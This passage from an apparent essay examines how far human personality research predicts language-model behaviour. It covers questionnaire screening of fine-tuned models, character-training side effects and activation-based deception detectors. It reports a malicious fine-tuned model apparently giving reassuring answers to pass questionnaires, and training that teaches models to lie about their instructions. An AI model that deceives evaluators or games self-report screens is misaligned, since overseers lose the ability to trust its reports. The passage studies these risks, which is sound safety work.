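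Lulla and colleagues go further, writing that their results reveal "latent persona structures" in language models and that fine-tuning induced the same psychological structures they had found in people. They also speculate that safety training suppresses psychopathic personas without removing them. Yet their evidence about the models consists of responses to questionnaires, dilemmas and a deception task. They acknowledge that they couldn't examine the internals of most of the models, and they leave it to future research to find the features responsible.

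Their description also mixes different theories of traits. They claim that the structures in models mirror human personality networks, but they estimated a network only for people. For the models, they compared average scores. Several scores could rise because of a single dark trait or because of a network of separate habits.

Zhang and colleagues have more direct evidence, since they changed features inside a model and observed the effects. They conclude that language models contain "controllable trait-like representations". The word "trait-like" is apt, because a feature can change behavior in many situations without being a stable tendency of the model.

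### Forecasting the effects of character training

Developers can use human findings without settling what a trait is. What they can do with those findings depends on which grade of transfer holds for the behavior they care about.

| What transfers | Forecasting side effects | Screening with questionnaires | Replacing human subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | Which behaviors might get worse | Not reliable enough | Trying out questions and procedures |
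| Profile | Which behaviors to test first | Which risks to check in a flagged model | Choosing hypotheses to test on people |
| Sizes | How much a behavior will change | Useful if self-reports also predict behavior strongly | Estimates for links that researchers have already checked |
| Process | What may happen in new situations | Direct checks of internal activations become more promising | Some questions that nobody has put to people |

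Suppose a company wants to make its chatbot more competitive. If human links between traits and behavior transfer only in direction, not in size, research on achievement and power in people can give the company a reason to test for cheating, but it can't show that the risk is small. If the sizes also matched, the company could estimate the risk numerically, but only within the range of trait levels that researchers had tested.

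If training selects characters from human text, popular beliefs about a trait may predict a model's behavior better than psychological data does. Even if surveys show that conscientious people commit certain frauds, a model trained to be conscientious will probably act as most writers imagine such a person would. When the beliefs and the data disagree, a developer should treat both predictions as possible and test for each.

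Marks and colleagues make forecasts of this kind without using correlations. For example, a developer may want a chatbot to keep its instructions secret. They expect that training it to claim it has no instructions would make it more willing to lie elsewhere, because the training rewards lying. Training it to reply that it can't share its instructions should avoid that side effect. They also suspect that training a model to deny having emotions could teach it that the Assistant hides its feelings. A developer can test either forecast by training two versions of the model and comparing them.

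### Screening models for risk

Lulla and colleagues hope that human personality research will help detect dangerous models. A questionnaire is easy to run, but it would screen models poorly if the link between traits and behavior were only as strong as it typically is in people.

Suppose the 50 most harmful of 1,000 fine-tuned models are dangerous, and a questionnaire is used to flag the 100 models with the worst scores. If scores and harmful behavior both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.30, the flagged group will include about 12 of the dangerous models. Picking 100 at random would find about 5, so the questionnaire helps, but it misses about 38 dangerous models and flags about 88 that aren't dangerous. Even with a correlation of 0.60, it would find only about 24 of the 50.

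In practice, the correlation could be lower or have the wrong sign. A model can learn to give reassuring answers, as the model trained on malicious responses in *ANCHOR* apparently did. A warm model might also score as safe on a human questionnaire even though its warmth makes it more willing to help with harmful requests. A bad score is a reason to test a model's behavior more thoroughly, but those tests are still needed when the score is good.

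If traits produced behavior through similar processes in people and models, methods that examine a model's internals would be more attractive. Marks and colleagues expect a deceptive Assistant to use many of the same internal representations that the model uses for deceptive people in text. If so, developers can build detectors from examples of human deception and apply them to the model's activations. These detectors wouldn't depend on the model describing itself honestly, but developers would still need to check that they predict its behavior.

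### Using models in place of people

Yehudai and colleagues suggest using conditioned models as a "computational sandbox" where social scientists can try out hypotheses before running expensive studies on people. They compare this to the use of model organisms in biology.

Simulating participants is sensible for modest purposes, since it can reveal that a question is confusing or that everyone will choose the same option. Estimating a new effect is much harder. Researchers can check simulated results only where human data already exist, which is where they need a simulation least. Elsewhere, they have to assume that simulated results still match human ones.

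A drug trial on mice can be informative about people because the two species inherited many of the same organs and chemical pathways. A language model resembles people because it was trained on text they wrote. That may be enough to predict what people would write in a survey, but it gives less reason to trust the model's predictions of what they would do when drunk, frightened or alone.

### Why a match is not new evidence about people

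Suppose psychologists suspect that valuing stimulation makes people violent, and a model conditioned on that value then writes more violent text. The model's text may not be independent evidence for their theory, because the model learned about such people from human writing, which may include the psychologists' own papers. If those papers were wrong, the model could repeat the error.

Let $H$ be the hypothesis about people, $T$ everything the model learned from, including its conditioning, and $M$ the model's results. If facts about people can reach the model only through $T$, then:

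$$P(H \mid T, M) = P(H \mid T)$$

Someone who already knew everything in $T$ would learn nothing more about people from $M$. But nobody has read all that text, so researchers can use a model to find patterns they had missed and form hypotheses from them. The evidence for these patterns is still what people wrote, including their stereotypes and mistakes, so testing the hypotheses properly requires new observations of people.

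The same problem affects a broader claim by Lulla and colleagues. They describe antisocial behavior as a pattern that recurs across biological and artificial intelligence, and suggest that it may arise in any sufficiently complex system that pursues goals among other agents. Their models aren't a second case independent of humans, because they learned from human text and were then trained further on antisocial answers.

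A better second case would be an AI system that had learned to deal with others without any human examples. Programs have already learned simpler tasks this way, reaching superhuman skill at chess and Go from scratch. If deceit, callousness and manipulation also appeared together in systems trained this way in a social environment, that would be evidence that these behaviors have a common source beyond human culture.
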